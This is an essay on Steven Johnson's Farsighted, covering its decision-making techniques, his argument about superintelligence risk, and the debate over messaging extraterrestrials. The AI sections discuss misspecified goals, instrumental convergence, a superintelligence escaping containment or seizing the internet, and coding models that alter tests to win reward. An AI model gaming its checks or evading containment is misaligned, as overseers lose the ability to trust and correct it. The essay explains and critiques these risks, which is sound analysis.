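# Steven Johnson's Farsighted: long-term decisions and the risk from superintelligence

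## The book and its method for hard choices

*Farsighted: How We Make the Decisions That Matter the Most* (2018), by the American science writer Steven Johnson, is about how to make slow, consequential choices well. Johnson, born in 1968, writes mostly on science and the history of ideas. His earlier books include *The Ghost Map*, on a cholera outbreak in Victorian London, and *Where Good Ideas Come From*. Since 2022 he has also worked at Google Labs on NotebookLM, an AI tool for research and note-taking.

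The book appeared on 4 September 2018, and its publisher, Penguin Random House (2018), marketed it as a book about choices ranging from whom to marry to how to end a war. The first three of its five parts follow the stages of a decision, which Johnson calls mapping, predicting and deciding. The fifth, "The Personal Choice", covers decisions within one life, and the fourth, "The Global Choice", covers decisions for the whole species. Johnson discusses AI risk in the fourth part as one of several global choices, alongside climate change and sending messages to other stars. The Publishers Weekly review, *Farsighted* (2018), singled out the question of whether to build superintelligent machines, meaning machines far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field.

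Johnson complains that earlier popular books on decisions dwell on snap judgments. Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink* is about first impressions, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made "System 1" a common name for the fast, automatic thinking that produces them. The New York Times reviewer made the same point in *How Do We Make the Long-Term Decisions That Matter?* (2018). According to a review republished by The Good Men Project, Johnson observes in the book that even laboratory research mostly gives people puzzles that expose a bias, and seldom gives them a complex decision.

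Some of the choices Johnson has in mind are long-horizon decisions, whose main consequences arrive decades or more later. He opens with one from around 1800, when New York had to decide what to do with Collect Pond, a source of fresh water in lower Manhattan that tanneries had polluted. The city considered a park there but filled the pond in, and builders put houses on top. The houses sank, the ground smelled, the residents left, and the district became the Five Points slum. On a podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, Johnson called this a 500-year mistake, because successful city parks tend to last that long.

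Most people have only one tool for such choices, the list of pros and cons. In *How to Make a Big Decision*, a newspaper essay adapted from the book, Johnson (2018) describes the list Charles Darwin made in July 1838 to decide whether to marry, with children on one side and "conversation of clever men at clubs" on the other. Such a list handles only a yes-or-no choice, gives every entry the same weight, and includes only what the writer already has in mind. Johnson quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that nobody can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him".

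In *Seeing into the Future*, a podcast interview that month, Johnson, Dixon and Chokshi (2018) discussed an obvious objection to any general method for hard choices. Every hard choice is unique, so it is unclear what general advice could consist of. Johnson answered that most of the useful techniques are tricks for seeing a situation in its full complexity, before the mind reduces it to a familiar pattern.

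### Mapping

The first stage produces what Johnson calls a full-spectrum map, an inventory of all the forces, options and blind spots that bear on a choice. The name comes from sound, where the full spectrum runs from the lowest bass to the highest treble. Johnson calls for a phase of divergence at this stage, in which the group collects perspectives and possibilities and puts off agreement until a later phase of consensus, when it narrows them down.

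Who is in the group matters a good deal. In the newspaper essay, Johnson cites mock trials that the social psychologist Samuel Sommers ran with all-white and racially mixed juries, all hearing the same kind of sexual assault case. The mixed juries considered more readings of the evidence, remembered it more accurately and deliberated with more persistence. A 2008 study led by the management professor Katherine Phillips found that diverse groups came closer to the truth but felt less sure of themselves. Diverse groups do better partly because their members bring different information. As Johnson and colleagues discuss, the presence of outsiders also seems to make insiders question their own assumptions, even when the outsiders say nothing.

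Even with the right people in the room, groups tend to discuss facts that everyone already has, and a fact that only one member holds may never come up. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus named this problem the hidden profile. One remedy is to assign roles and tell each member, "You are the expert on this", so that each has a reason to share what the others don't know. George Washington's defence of New York in 1776, another of Johnson's recurring stories, shows how much can depend on one person's knowledge. General Nathanael Greene knew the ground in Brooklyn better than anyone else in Washington's circle, but he fell ill, and the British came round through Jamaica Pass, a route that Washington had not thought to defend.

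The map also has to contain more than one option. In a 1984 study of 78 decisions by senior managers in the United States and Canada, the business school professor Paul Nutt found that the managers looked for a new option in only 15 percent of cases. In a later study, he found that only 29 percent of decision-makers had considered more than one alternative. Participants who had considered only one judged the decision a failure more than half the time, while those who had considered at least two judged it a success two-thirds of the time. Johnson concludes that people should turn a "whether or not" question into a "which one" question. Nutt's figures support this advice, but they are correlations based on participants' ratings of their own decisions. Managers with the time and skill to look for alternatives may also do better for other reasons, so the figures don't show how much of the difference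 comes from considering more options.

Johnson's example is the High Line, an abandoned elevated railway on the west side of Manhattan. For about twenty years the city and the railway interests argued only over who would pay to tear it down. Then an artist, a photographer and a writer, who had no part in the official talks, proposed keeping it and making it a park. The city administration at first dismissed the idea as fanciful, but the High Line is now one of New York's best-known parks. Johnson concludes that fringe voices should be included during mapping, though he admitted in the interview that he has no clear rule for how much extremism to allow.

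### Predicting

Next the group has to predict where each path leads. Johnson draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long-running studies of expert forecasts found that most experts predict badly and that the famous ones do worse. The better forecasters were what Tetlock called foxes, people who know many small things, as opposed to hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea. According to Johnson, a fox does alone what a diverse group does together. In the interview he called the good forecasters significantly better than average, but the Good Men Project review quotes the book as saying they "only slightly outperformed chance". Both can be true, since the average forecaster did worse than chance.

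Johnson wants people to test or model a system when they can. The Boston Review's review of *Farsighted* lists the book's examples: weather prediction, randomised controlled trials in medicine, environmental simulations and military planning. Many large choices can't be tested or modelled in these ways. When Johnson moved his family from New York to California, for example, no researcher could have run a trial in which ten other families moved and ten stayed at home for comparison.

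Scenario planning means writing several different stories of the future instead of one forecast. Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. According to the host of the Intercontinental Exchange podcast, they imagined oil rising from $2 to $10 a barrel, and by 1975 the price had reached $13. Johnson prefers a short version that he learned from Peter Schwartz, another pioneer of the method: write one story in which things get better, one in which they get worse and one in which they get weird. In the newspaper essay he asks for all three for every option, so a choice among four options needs twelve stories. The weird story is the most useful, because people already tell themselves the other two. Johnson thinks that even if none of the stories comes true, people who have rehearsed several futures cope better with the one that arrives.

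The premortem, an exercise by the psychologist Gary Klein, comes later, when a group has almost settled on a plan. Its members assume that the plan has failed and tell the story of how it happened. In *How to Make a Decision You Won’t Regret, According to Science*, Johnson contrasts this with the usual approach of asking whether anyone sees a flaw, to which a committed team tends to answer no. When people have to explain a failure they take as given, they find causes they would otherwise have missed. Johnson's evidence for this is mostly Klein's own experience with the technique. A red team serves a similar purpose but uses different people, who are told to attack the plan or to find another explanation for the evidence.

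### Deciding

Sometimes the mapping and the stories produce a clear winner. If they don't, Johnson suggests keeping score, and he compares two ways to do it.

One method is to score each option against the decision-maker's values. The decision-maker lists what matters, gives each value a weight between 0 and 1, and grades every option on every value from 1 to 100. Each option's score is the sum of its grades multiplied by their weights. Johnson suggests weights of 0.90 for children and 0.25 for clever conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that Darwin is deciding whether to marry and gives marriage 90 for children and 30 for conversation, and bachelorhood 5 and 90. Marriage then scores 81 + 7.5 = 88.5 and bachelorhood 4.5 + 22.5 = 27. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin had a cruder version he called moral algebra, which involved listing pros and cons in two columns and crossing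 out entries of equal weight on opposite sides.

The other way scores harms. In the interview Johnson described a "bad events table" from Google's original patent for its self-driving car. At each moment the software lists what could go wrong, from a dented mirror to the death of two pedestrians, and gives every event a probability and a magnitude. Multiplying the two gives a score. An illustrative table with two rows is enough to show the point:

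| Bad event | Probability | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Fatal collision | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 |

The scrape is 500 times as likely as the collision, yet the collision weighs 20 times as much. A plain list of pros and cons would give them one line each, and many people would leave the collision off as too improbable. Johnson values the table because it forces people to consider what he calls "the highly unlikely catastrophe". He would use the table alongside the list, not instead of it.

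*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a Google patent that fits Johnson's description, works through a fuller example. A car waits behind a truck that partly hides a traffic light. Moving to the left lane would raise its chance of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 percent, a gain the inventors value at 30 points. The move also carries risks. Being hit from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 percent, which multiply to 3 points. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, which multiply to 1 point. Four other risks of similar or smaller size bring the total to 8. Subtracting that from the gain leaves 22 points, above the threshold of 10, so the car moves.

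If the planned route turns right at the light, though, spoiling it adds another 50 points to the table, and the car stays put. A missed turn counts fifty times as much as the risk to a pedestrian. That is not absurd, since the missed turn is certain and the accident is a one-in-100,000 chance, but the result depends on magnitudes that the inventors had to choose. If they had set the magnitude of the pedestrian accident at ten million instead of 100,000, that row would have scored 100 and outweighed everything else.

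Johnson doesn't tell readers to obey either score. He also advises taking time over a choice and favouring paths that can be changed later. He mentions a rule for when to stop deliberating from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who acts at about 70 percent certainty. Johnson likes the rule because full certainty never comes.

### The bin Laden raid

The book's recurring example is the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011. Johnson focuses on the nine months before the raid, while most accounts concentrate on the minutes the soldiers spent on the ground. He divides those months into two decisions: whether the man in the compound was bin Laden, and what to do if he was.

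On the first, officials began with open brainstorming in which no idea was too foolish. Someone proposed using hidden loudspeakers to announce the voice of Allah and call the residents into the street. On the second, they weighed bombing the compound against sending in a team, and argued over whether to warn Pakistan. According to Kirkus Reviews, they examined 37 ways into the compound.

They had in mind a recent failure, the mistaken belief that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Mike Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had written much of the official report on that mistake. According to TED's *Facing a tough decision*, Leiter commissioned a red team in late April 2011 to look for other explanations for the compound.

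The planners also asked how a successful raid might still go wrong. One risk was that Pakistan, furious at the breach of its airspace, would close the main supply route to American forces in Afghanistan. So months before the raid, the United States quietly announced a large expansion of a northern route through Russia and other countries. Johnson told Intercontinental Exchange that relations with Pakistan did go bad after the raid, though a little later than the planners had feared.

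The bin Laden example illustrates well how the techniques fit together, but it is weaker evidence that they work. Johnson picked a success, and the planners were never certain that bin Laden was there, so the same process could have ended at the wrong house. The reviewer in Boston Review points out that the planners also knew exactly what they wanted, which people facing a large choice often don't.

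### Novels as practice

Johnson gives almost as much room to George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* as to the raid. People can't try out a marriage or a move in advance, but a novel lets them follow someone else through one. It also shows how a single choice can involve love, money, family and the quarrels of a town, which is the full-spectrum view that mapping requires. And because a novelist can report what characters are thinking, readers get practice at guessing how other people will react, which they need when a decision affects someone else. In support, Johnson cites an essay by Tooby and Cosmides on why people evolved to spend so much time on events that never happened.

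Boston Review's critic reports that Johnson grants in the book that the science is unsettled on whether reading fiction improves people's decisions: people who read novels do somewhat better at understanding other minds, but the one study that claimed to show a causal effect failed to replicate.

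## What Johnson says about superintelligence

In the 2018 interview, Johnson gave climate change and "the potential threat from superintelligence and AI" as two examples of the choices in *Farsighted* that whole societies face. Reviewers also say the book covers AI. The Publishers Weekly reviewer describes the machines as ones that "might ultimately outsmart their creators". Adam Grant, the psychologist who reviewed the book for The New York Times, sees the question as which AI people should release into the world, and counts it among the dilemmas "confronting us now". The Financial Times reviewer, as quoted on the bookselling site Tertulia, mentions examples ranging from 17th-century urban planning to "contemporary artificial intelligence".

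Climate change probably takes up more of the book than superintelligence does. New Scientist's reviewer, quoted on the bookseller Akademika's site, praises the "ample space" Johnson gives it, and the Wall Street Journal's reviewer also singled it out when discussing the global decisions.

None of these accounts explains why Johnson thinks superintelligent machines would be dangerous. He makes that argument in an essay, *Superintelligence Now!*, in How We Get To Next, a magazine about the future of science and technology. He probably wrote it in 2015, since it draws on an article that the blogger Tim Urban published that year. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, reported the essay on its site and quoted the part on planning for distant threats. Johnson's main source is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The argument has four premises: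 a search can find solutions that its designers did not foresee, human genius is not the upper limit of intelligence, a machine can do enormous harm without malice, and people will struggle to contain something cleverer than themselves. Of these ideas, the reviews of the book mention only that machines could outsmart people, so the others can safely be attributed only to the essay.

### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

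Johnson begins with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran at the University of Sussex around the turn of the century. They wanted to know whether evolutionary software could design an oscillator, a circuit that puts out a regularly repeating signal. Computers use oscillators to time their processors, and synthesizers use them to make sounds. The software used a simple version of natural selection. It connected a set of transistors at random, kept the arrangements whose output came closest to a steady pulse, changed those at random, and repeated the process for many generations.

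The process settled on a reliable sine wave, almost indistinguishable from the output of an oscillator designed by a human engineer. But when Bird and Layzell examined the board, they could find no oscillating circuit on it. The process had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from other computers in the room. Their clocks gave off radio waves in time with their own oscillators. The researchers had not supplied an antenna, but they eventually found that the printed tracks on the circuit board were acting as one, and that the transistors were amplifying the very faint signal the tracks picked up.

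The researchers had scored only the output, so a circuit that picked up a signal from a nearby computer could score as well as one that generated its own. They had also assumed that the search could use only the parts they had provided. Johnson describes the result as an escape from "the boundaries of the simulation", which can't be quite right, because a purely simulated circuit could not have received radio waves from a real computer. The transistors and tracks must have been physical hardware, so the search could use anything in the room that affected them, even if no one had thought of it.

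Johnson treats the experiment as a preview of superintelligence. He writes that "some sort of evolutionary algorithm" will probably produce the first superintelligent machine, and that people will then risk being "fundamentally incapable of understanding how the thinking machine works". His forecast about the method has not held up. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train them by gradient descent, which calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the model's error, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. An evolutionary search instead changes a design at random and keeps whatever scores well. *The Future of AI Is Thrilling, Terrifying, Confusing, and Fascinating* (Thompson, 2022), with Johnson as the guest, discusses GPT-3, a language model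 that became able to summarise and make arguments through training to predict the next word.

With gradient descent, people still write the test and the search still finds the mechanism, so the change of method matters less than it might seem. Because nobody designed the individual parts, nobody can look up what they are for.

Still, "fundamentally incapable" is too strong even for Johnson's own example, since Bird and Layzell did find the radio. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work, face a similar task on a much larger scale, but it is easier in one respect because they can read every weight exactly, change it and see what happens. They have worked out many individual mechanisms but have no complete account of how any leading model works. Johnson's point about opacity therefore holds in a weaker form, since people partly understand today's models and can understand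 more with effort. A machine far cleverer than the people examining it might be much harder to understand, but no one has yet been able to examine one.

### Beyond Einstein

Johnson takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the idea that a village idiot and Albert Einstein would be almost the same point on a scale of all possible minds, and that human bias leads people to put them at opposite ends. Johnson adds that both are unfathomably intelligent to a mouse. He also quotes Bostrom's remark that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". On this view, humans started one because they got there first, not because evolution had made them ideal for the job. So if a machine reached Einstein's level, there would be no particular reason for its intelligence to stop there.

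Bostrom also has positive reasons to expect machines to go further. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, mentions several: software is much easier to copy and edit than a brain, and its memory and processing power are much easier to expand.

This doesn't prove there is no ceiling. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI research might run into a wall because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. Bengio pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Computers might then end up about as smart as humans, but with faster access to much more knowledge. Bengio, who has since become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risk, offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody could do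 better than an informed guess. Even if the wall exists, AI would still have the advantage that it can be copied. A million copies of an Einstein-level mind, working on the same problem, could do things that no group of humans could.

How quickly a machine would pass the human level is a separate matter. Johnson imagines "recursive, self-learning algorithms" carrying the first true AI straight past Einstein. Bostrom has a simple model of how this could happen, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving further:

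rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

For example, suppose the difficulty stays at 10 and human developers put in a constant effort of 20, so the system gains 2 points of intelligence a year. If the system becomes able to do its own AI research, with effort equal to its intelligence, it gains 10 points a year when its intelligence is 100 and 20 a year when it is 200. Growth is then exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, growth returns to a constant rate. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down, as Bengio's wall would imply.

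The economist Robin Hanson has a serious objection to Bostrom's conclusion that a single project might pull so far ahead that it could impose its goals on the world. Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules. In his view, there is no one place to improve it, and innovation happens all over the economy. A single project would have to outpace everyone else in many areas at once, and Hanson sees no plausible way for it to do so. The researcher Katja Grace raised a related doubt about the model itself. Using funding as a stand-in for effort, she found surprisingly little evidence that more effort on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves.

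Brundage replies that Bostrom only needs to show that a rapid takeoff is possible and worth preparing for. He adds that Bostrom's work on safe design would be useful for weaker systems even if no dominant one ever appeared. This seems right, but it means treating Bostrom's most dramatic scenario as a risk rather than a prediction. Johnson has to concede less, because none of his four premises requires one project to win. Several companies could each build a machine with a dangerous goal.

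### Harm without malice

Johnson writes that a superintelligence need not become self-aware or turn on its makers, the way machines usually do in films. It might have some alien kind of consciousness, or it might be a vast collection of calculations that can plan and act without any sense of self. Bostrom worries about people describing a goal slightly wrong, and spends almost no time on evil machines either.

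A superintelligent machine told to maximise human happiness might send nanobots into every brain on the planet to stimulate the pleasure centres permanently, leaving everyone, in Johnson's phrase, as "grinning zombies". Urban tells a story about a robot arm whose makers instruct it to write "We love our customers" by hand, and which ends up destroying the universe. In Johnson's own version, people ask for an oscillator and the machine turns the planet and every living creature on it into one.

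In these stories, a badly framed goal explains why the machine makes the wrong thing, but not why it would take over the planet to do it. Bostrom explains this with two theses, which Brundage describes but Johnson leaves out of the essay. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A mind as intelligent as Einstein's could have the sole aim of counting the blades of grass in a yard. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal: surviving, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine built to make oscillators can make more of them if it has more metal and energy, and none if somebody switches it off.

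The two theses also answer a complaint by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in an essay on Edge, that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Many films deserve that criticism, but Bostrom's argument doesn't assume that an AI would lust for power, only that it would have a goal that power would help it achieve.

Today's models provide some support for Johnson's point. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a grader scores the results, much as the software in Sussex scored circuits. Coding models trained this way sometimes alter the tests, or write code that passes only those tests, instead of fixing the program. AI researchers call this behavior reward hacking, and it can occur without any malice.

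But reward hacking doesn't quite fit Johnson's happiness story. The problem is that training rewarded the shortcut, not that the model misunderstood an instruction, since a language model can often identify its shortcut as something the user didn't want. The oscillator is a better guide to this than the nanobots, because Bird and Layzell also didn't put what they wanted into words, and their mistake was in how they scored the results. So developers would have to reward the right things as well as give clearer instructions. Reward hacking shows that training can produce behavior that exploits gaps in a score, but it doesn't show that a badly chosen score would end in extinction.

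### The containment problem

If people can't be sure of giving a machine the right goal, they might try to confine it where it can do no damage. Johnson uses the phrase "containment problem" for the difficulty of keeping a superintelligence within bounds while still using it, and he recommends Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, in which an inventor holds an intelligent robot captive. One proposal is an "oracle", a machine that can only answer questions. Brundage reports that Bostrom considered oracles and other options, and found most of the intuitively appealing approaches to safety surprisingly dangerous.

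Johnson argues that the jailers would have to out-think a prisoner far more intelligent than they are. He compares them to a mouse scheming to influence human technology so that nobody invents the mousetrap. When Bird and Layzell ran the Sussex experiment, they did not think of the other computers in the room as part of it. A superintelligence might similarly get out by routes that its makers had overlooked, and Johnson suggests that it might take over the NASDAQ stock exchange, a swarm of nanobots or the internet.

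The mouse comparison makes the human position look worse than it is, because mice did not build humans, but humans do build AI systems. Developers decide what a machine learns from and which networks it can reach, and they can test copies of it before they use it. If Hanson is right that no project will pull far ahead of the others, developers could also use some AI systems to monitor others of similar ability, provided they had reason to trust the monitoring systems.

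But each of these precautions covers only the routes someone has thought of. Complete isolation would also make the machine useless. Even an oracle affects the world when someone acts on its answers, and people who could check all those answers themselves would have little need for a superintelligence.

### How AI ranks against other threats

Johnson does not estimate how likely superintelligence is in the next century or so, joking that the question is beyond his "middling intelligence". But he says Bostrom and Urban made him think it "much more likely than I had previously believed".

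In the How We Get To Next essay, Johnson writes that superintelligence is less likely than "already existing threats like climate change or nuclear proliferation", because nobody had yet designed a computer that came close to human intelligence. But he suspects that if it does emerge, it would be more of an "existential threat" than environmental or nuclear catastrophes, by which he means one that could end the entire species. He later used probability and magnitude as the two columns of the bad events table in *Farsighted*, but the essay has no figures for either.

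Johnson's reason for the low probability is out of date. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter describing AI as of 2024, disputes the usual story that general AI is still to come, arguing that today's AI already seems "general". Current models match or surpass people at a good deal of intellectual work, which no computer did when Johnson wrote. Superintelligence may still be less certain than climate change, which is already happening, but the absence of anything close to human intelligence is no longer a reason to say so.

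Johnson's judgment about the magnitude of the risk doesn't depend on the date. He gives no separate argument for it, but it follows fairly naturally from his premises about goals and containment. A nuclear war or extreme warming could kill enormous numbers of people, but the survivors could try to adapt. A superintelligence with a badly framed goal might keep acting against them and could anticipate what they did.

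Johnson also allows that the warnings may prove to be false alarms, either because true AI is far harder to build than people expect or because people discover new techniques that reduce the danger in time. AI's progress since the book was published has made the first possibility much harder to count on.

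## Climate change, AI and messages to the stars compared

Johnson groups climate change, superintelligence and messages to other stars because each involves acting now on harm that would fall on later generations. In a 2018 discussion of *Farsighted* with colleagues, he explained how the messages got into the book. People were already thinking about the climate on a scale of 100 years and about superintelligence on a scale of 50 or 100, so he wondered what was the longest-term decision anyone could contemplate. Zander Rose of the Long Now Foundation heard him talking about this and told him about METI (Messaging Extraterrestrial Intelligence), a group debating whether to send messages to planets that might support life.

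### Is this kind of foresight new?

In the 2018 interview, Johnson said one point of the book was that people today think further ahead than their reputation for short attention spans suggests. He called the central place of climate change in politics "a sign of progress". He thought superintelligence was an even better example because people were debating something that was not yet a problem.

He argues this more fully in his 2015 essay in How We Get To Next, where he says human planning has almost never reached beyond a few years. He considers some apparent exceptions. Rulers built pyramids and monuments to last for centuries, but mostly to preserve the order they already had. The founders of democracies came closer, since they made the rules flexible enough to cope with problems nobody had yet discovered, but they weren't trying to prevent a particular threat. The closest parallel he finds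 is religious believers who change how they live because of a Judgement Day that may be millennia away.

Johnson also asked the founders of Long Now for historical examples. One of them, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, suggested that the Dutch may have planned their dykes for 100-year floods, and that Japanese villagers apparently built with tsunamis in mind. But he thought these threats were "more cyclical than emergent". A cyclical threat has happened before, so builders can judge from past floods roughly how high to make a dyke. An emergent threat comes from something new, so people have to predict it from trends, models and arguments. All three of Johnson's cases are emergent. Kelly thought planning for such threats was new because people now expect their grandchildren's world to be markedly different from their own.

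Johnson adds that earlier generations lacked the tools. He imagines inventors in the early 1800s meeting to discuss what coal smoke would do to the climate in two centuries. They could not have had that conversation, because nobody could measure the carbon in the air or simulate its effect on temperature.

This is mostly right, but Johnson overstates how new the ability is. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's cheap coal could not last because its coal use was growing. William Gladstone, then in charge of the budget, drew on this argument the next year when he proposed paying down the national debt. The threat was emergent, and Gladstone's proposal was meant to help people not yet born.

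Debating a threat also doesn't guarantee action on it. In the essay, Johnson compares the AI debate of 2015 to the global warming debate of the late 1980s, when a small group of scientists and public intellectuals was warning of a crisis several generations away. The climate record since then is not very encouraging. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, although they might have risen further without the debate. Johnson concedes in the essay that "we're still not experts at this kind of thinking".

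The ozone layer is a better example for Johnson. In 1987, thirteen years after chemists first warned that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases could destroy it, governments agreed to cut production. But only a few companies made most of these chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. People can evidently act on a slow, emergent threat, at least when acting is fairly cheap.

### The argument over messaging

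Johnson's main treatment of METI outside the book is "Greetings, E.T. (Please Don't Murder Us.)", a 2017 article in The New York Times Magazine. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar exploration, praised him for talking to both sides of a bitter dispute.

The dispute goes back to 1974, when the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. The message had 1,679 binary digits, the product of the primes 23 and 73, so a recipient who arranges them in a rectangle has very few shapes to test. The correct rectangle shows a simple picture of humans and their planet. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, asked the International Astronomical Union to denounce such messages. Senders have still made about a dozen more attempts, and the discovery of thousands of planets around other stars has given them better targets.

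Douglas Vakoch, who leads METI International, wants to send many more messages. In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he argued that listening can only find civilisations that choose to transmit. Others may also be listening and waiting for the newcomer to show interest, and if every civilisation waits, none will hear from another.

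Both sides accept that anyone who answered would probably be much older than human civilisation. In a passage of the article quoted in *Should we be messaging the stars?*, Johnson supposes that the universe is exactly 14 billion years old and points out that people have used radio for only the last 100 of those years. If another civilisation were ahead of our timetable by a tenth of one percent, it would have had radio for

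14,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 14,000,000 years.

A civilisation the same distance behind would have no radio and could not receive the message, so the younger ones drop out.

The figure of 14 million years depends on civilisations lasting that long. Suppose instead that each one uses radio for L years and that new ones appear at a steady rate. Those using radio today would then have had it for times spread evenly between 0 and L years, and the chance that a given one has had it for less than a century would be 100/L. That is 10 percent if L is 1,000 and 0.01 percent if L is a million.

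Vakoch points out that very short lifetimes would also make contact unlikely. The astronomer Frank Drake's rule of thumb was that if civilisations last a thousand years, our galaxy has about a thousand of them. In a disc 100,000 light years across, they would be roughly 3,000 light years apart, and most would be gone before a message arrived. So anyone who answers is very likely to be older than we are, though not necessarily by millions of years. An older civilisation need not be more advanced, since Centauri Dreams suggests that technology may reach plateaus.

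Critics fear contact with a stronger civilisation because of human history. Johnson's article quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared a visit by aliens to Columbus's landing in America, and the science fiction writer and astrophysicist David Brin, who said that every known contact of this kind had at least brought pain. Vakoch replied to Mounk that Columbus came without an invitation from Native Americans. His example shows that silence doesn't protect against explorers who are already on their way, but inviting them could still be dangerous.

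Brin doesn't expect an invasion either. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, he argues that the critics need only show that harm over interstellar distances is physically possible, and that a rocket hitting a planet at a tenth of the speed of light would do terrible damage. He wants wide public consultation before anyone takes an irreversible step, and he doesn't rule out sending messages afterwards.

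Supporters of METI answer that we can no longer hide, because radio, television and radar signals have been leaking into space for decades. Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations, develops this argument in *It's Too Late to Worry That the Aliens Will Find Us*. He says that only a society near our own level could pick up a deliberate message while missing our television and radar, and that such a society is no threat. Any society able to harm us, he argues, could find us without the message.

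Experts disagree about how far away the leakage can be detected. In *Whispering At The Stars*, the physicist James Benford (2017) argues that television and ordinary radar are too weak and unfocused to stand out from the noise at other stars. But one of his readers posted an older calculation by the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan, who found that a telescope like Arecibo could detect the most powerful Cold War radars from 15 light years away, a range that includes only about 40 stars. A much bigger array of antennas could detect them from 250 light years away, so Shostak's point is strongest for neighbours with very large telescopes.

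Even there, it assumes that they are looking. Brin asks why METI's supporters work so hard to attract attention if everyone dangerous already knows about us. Vakoch answers that an advanced civilisation knows we exist but doesn't know that we want to talk. His answer is consistent, but it implies that a message changes something, and nobody knows how the recipients would respond. Vakoch also conceded to Mounk that a powerful signal could reveal us for the first time to someone a thousand light years away, though he considers such distant stars poor targets.

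They also disagreed about how to weigh the gamble. Vakoch thinks people suffer from omission bias, a tendency to assume that doing something is riskier than doing nothing, as when someone refuses a useful vaccine. Mounk compared METI to eating an unknown berry in a forest. A starving person should perhaps try it, but someone with enough food has good reason not to. Vakoch replied that humanity may be closer to starving than Mounk supposes. When he surveyed people around the world about what to tell another civilisation, one of the strongest messages was "Please help". An old civilisation might know how to survive, but it might have nothing useful to tell us, and we cannot estimate the odds of either.

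Shostak's more practical worry is that a rule against powerful transmissions could burden our descendants for as long as the species lasts. It might restrict signals to future colonies in the solar system, or the radar that tracks dangerous comets. The objection works against a permanent ban, but Brin says the critics never proposed one. According to the science journalist Keith Cooper (2017), in *METI*, Shostak also suspects that any conference on the risks would decide against transmitting, because nobody could show the risk to be zero. Cooper thinks he is probably right about that, and suggests spending a century on telescopes and small probes before transmitting, so that people at least know whom they are addressing.

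### Who gets to decide

Nine critics, including Brin, Benford and the former diplomat Michael Michaud, replied to Johnson in July 2017. In their letter, Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), they welcomed his view that humanity needs a way to make long-term decisions that could threaten its future. But they denied that METI is scientific exploration and called it an attempt to provoke a reaction from aliens whose intentions nobody knows. They thought aliens would be more likely to see us as a threat than to want our resources, because engineers are already designing interstellar probes. This is a reason for caution, but silence would not remove it, because the probes would eventually reveal us too.

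The critics complain mainly about procedure. They point to the Asilomar conferences of the 1970s, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering while it was still largely theoretical. Astronomers have found it much harder to reach a similar agreement. In 2000 the International Academy of Astronautics gave the United Nations a proposal for an international process to decide on messages to the stars. The critics say the U.N. "noted the report and filed it."

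Researchers agreed on what to do if they detected a signal, including consulting others before answering, but the agreement has no legal force. A second protocol, on sending unprompted messages, failed. Brin says a small group of radio astronomers removed the call for consultation, and Michaud resigned from the commissions in protest. Shostak defends the academy's SETI group for refusing to ban transmissions. The academy has since revisited the rules on detection. Garrett and Denning (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, describe a task group that started work in 2022 and drafted a new declaration. The draft covers what people should do after they find a signal, so it leaves open who may send one first.

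In practice, a handful of people can decide to send a message to the stars. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) describes an earlier transmission whose content two people created and perhaps 20 helped send. Vakoch told Nautilus, in *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering*, that a requirement for international consultation is "almost impossible to enforce".

### A reply could come in 2042

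In the 2018 interview, Johnson said that METI "can't have a consequence" for at least 5,000 to 50,000 years because of the distances. That fits the Arecibo message, which will take 25,000 years to reach M13. But eleven months before the interview, METI International had sent a message to a much nearer target.

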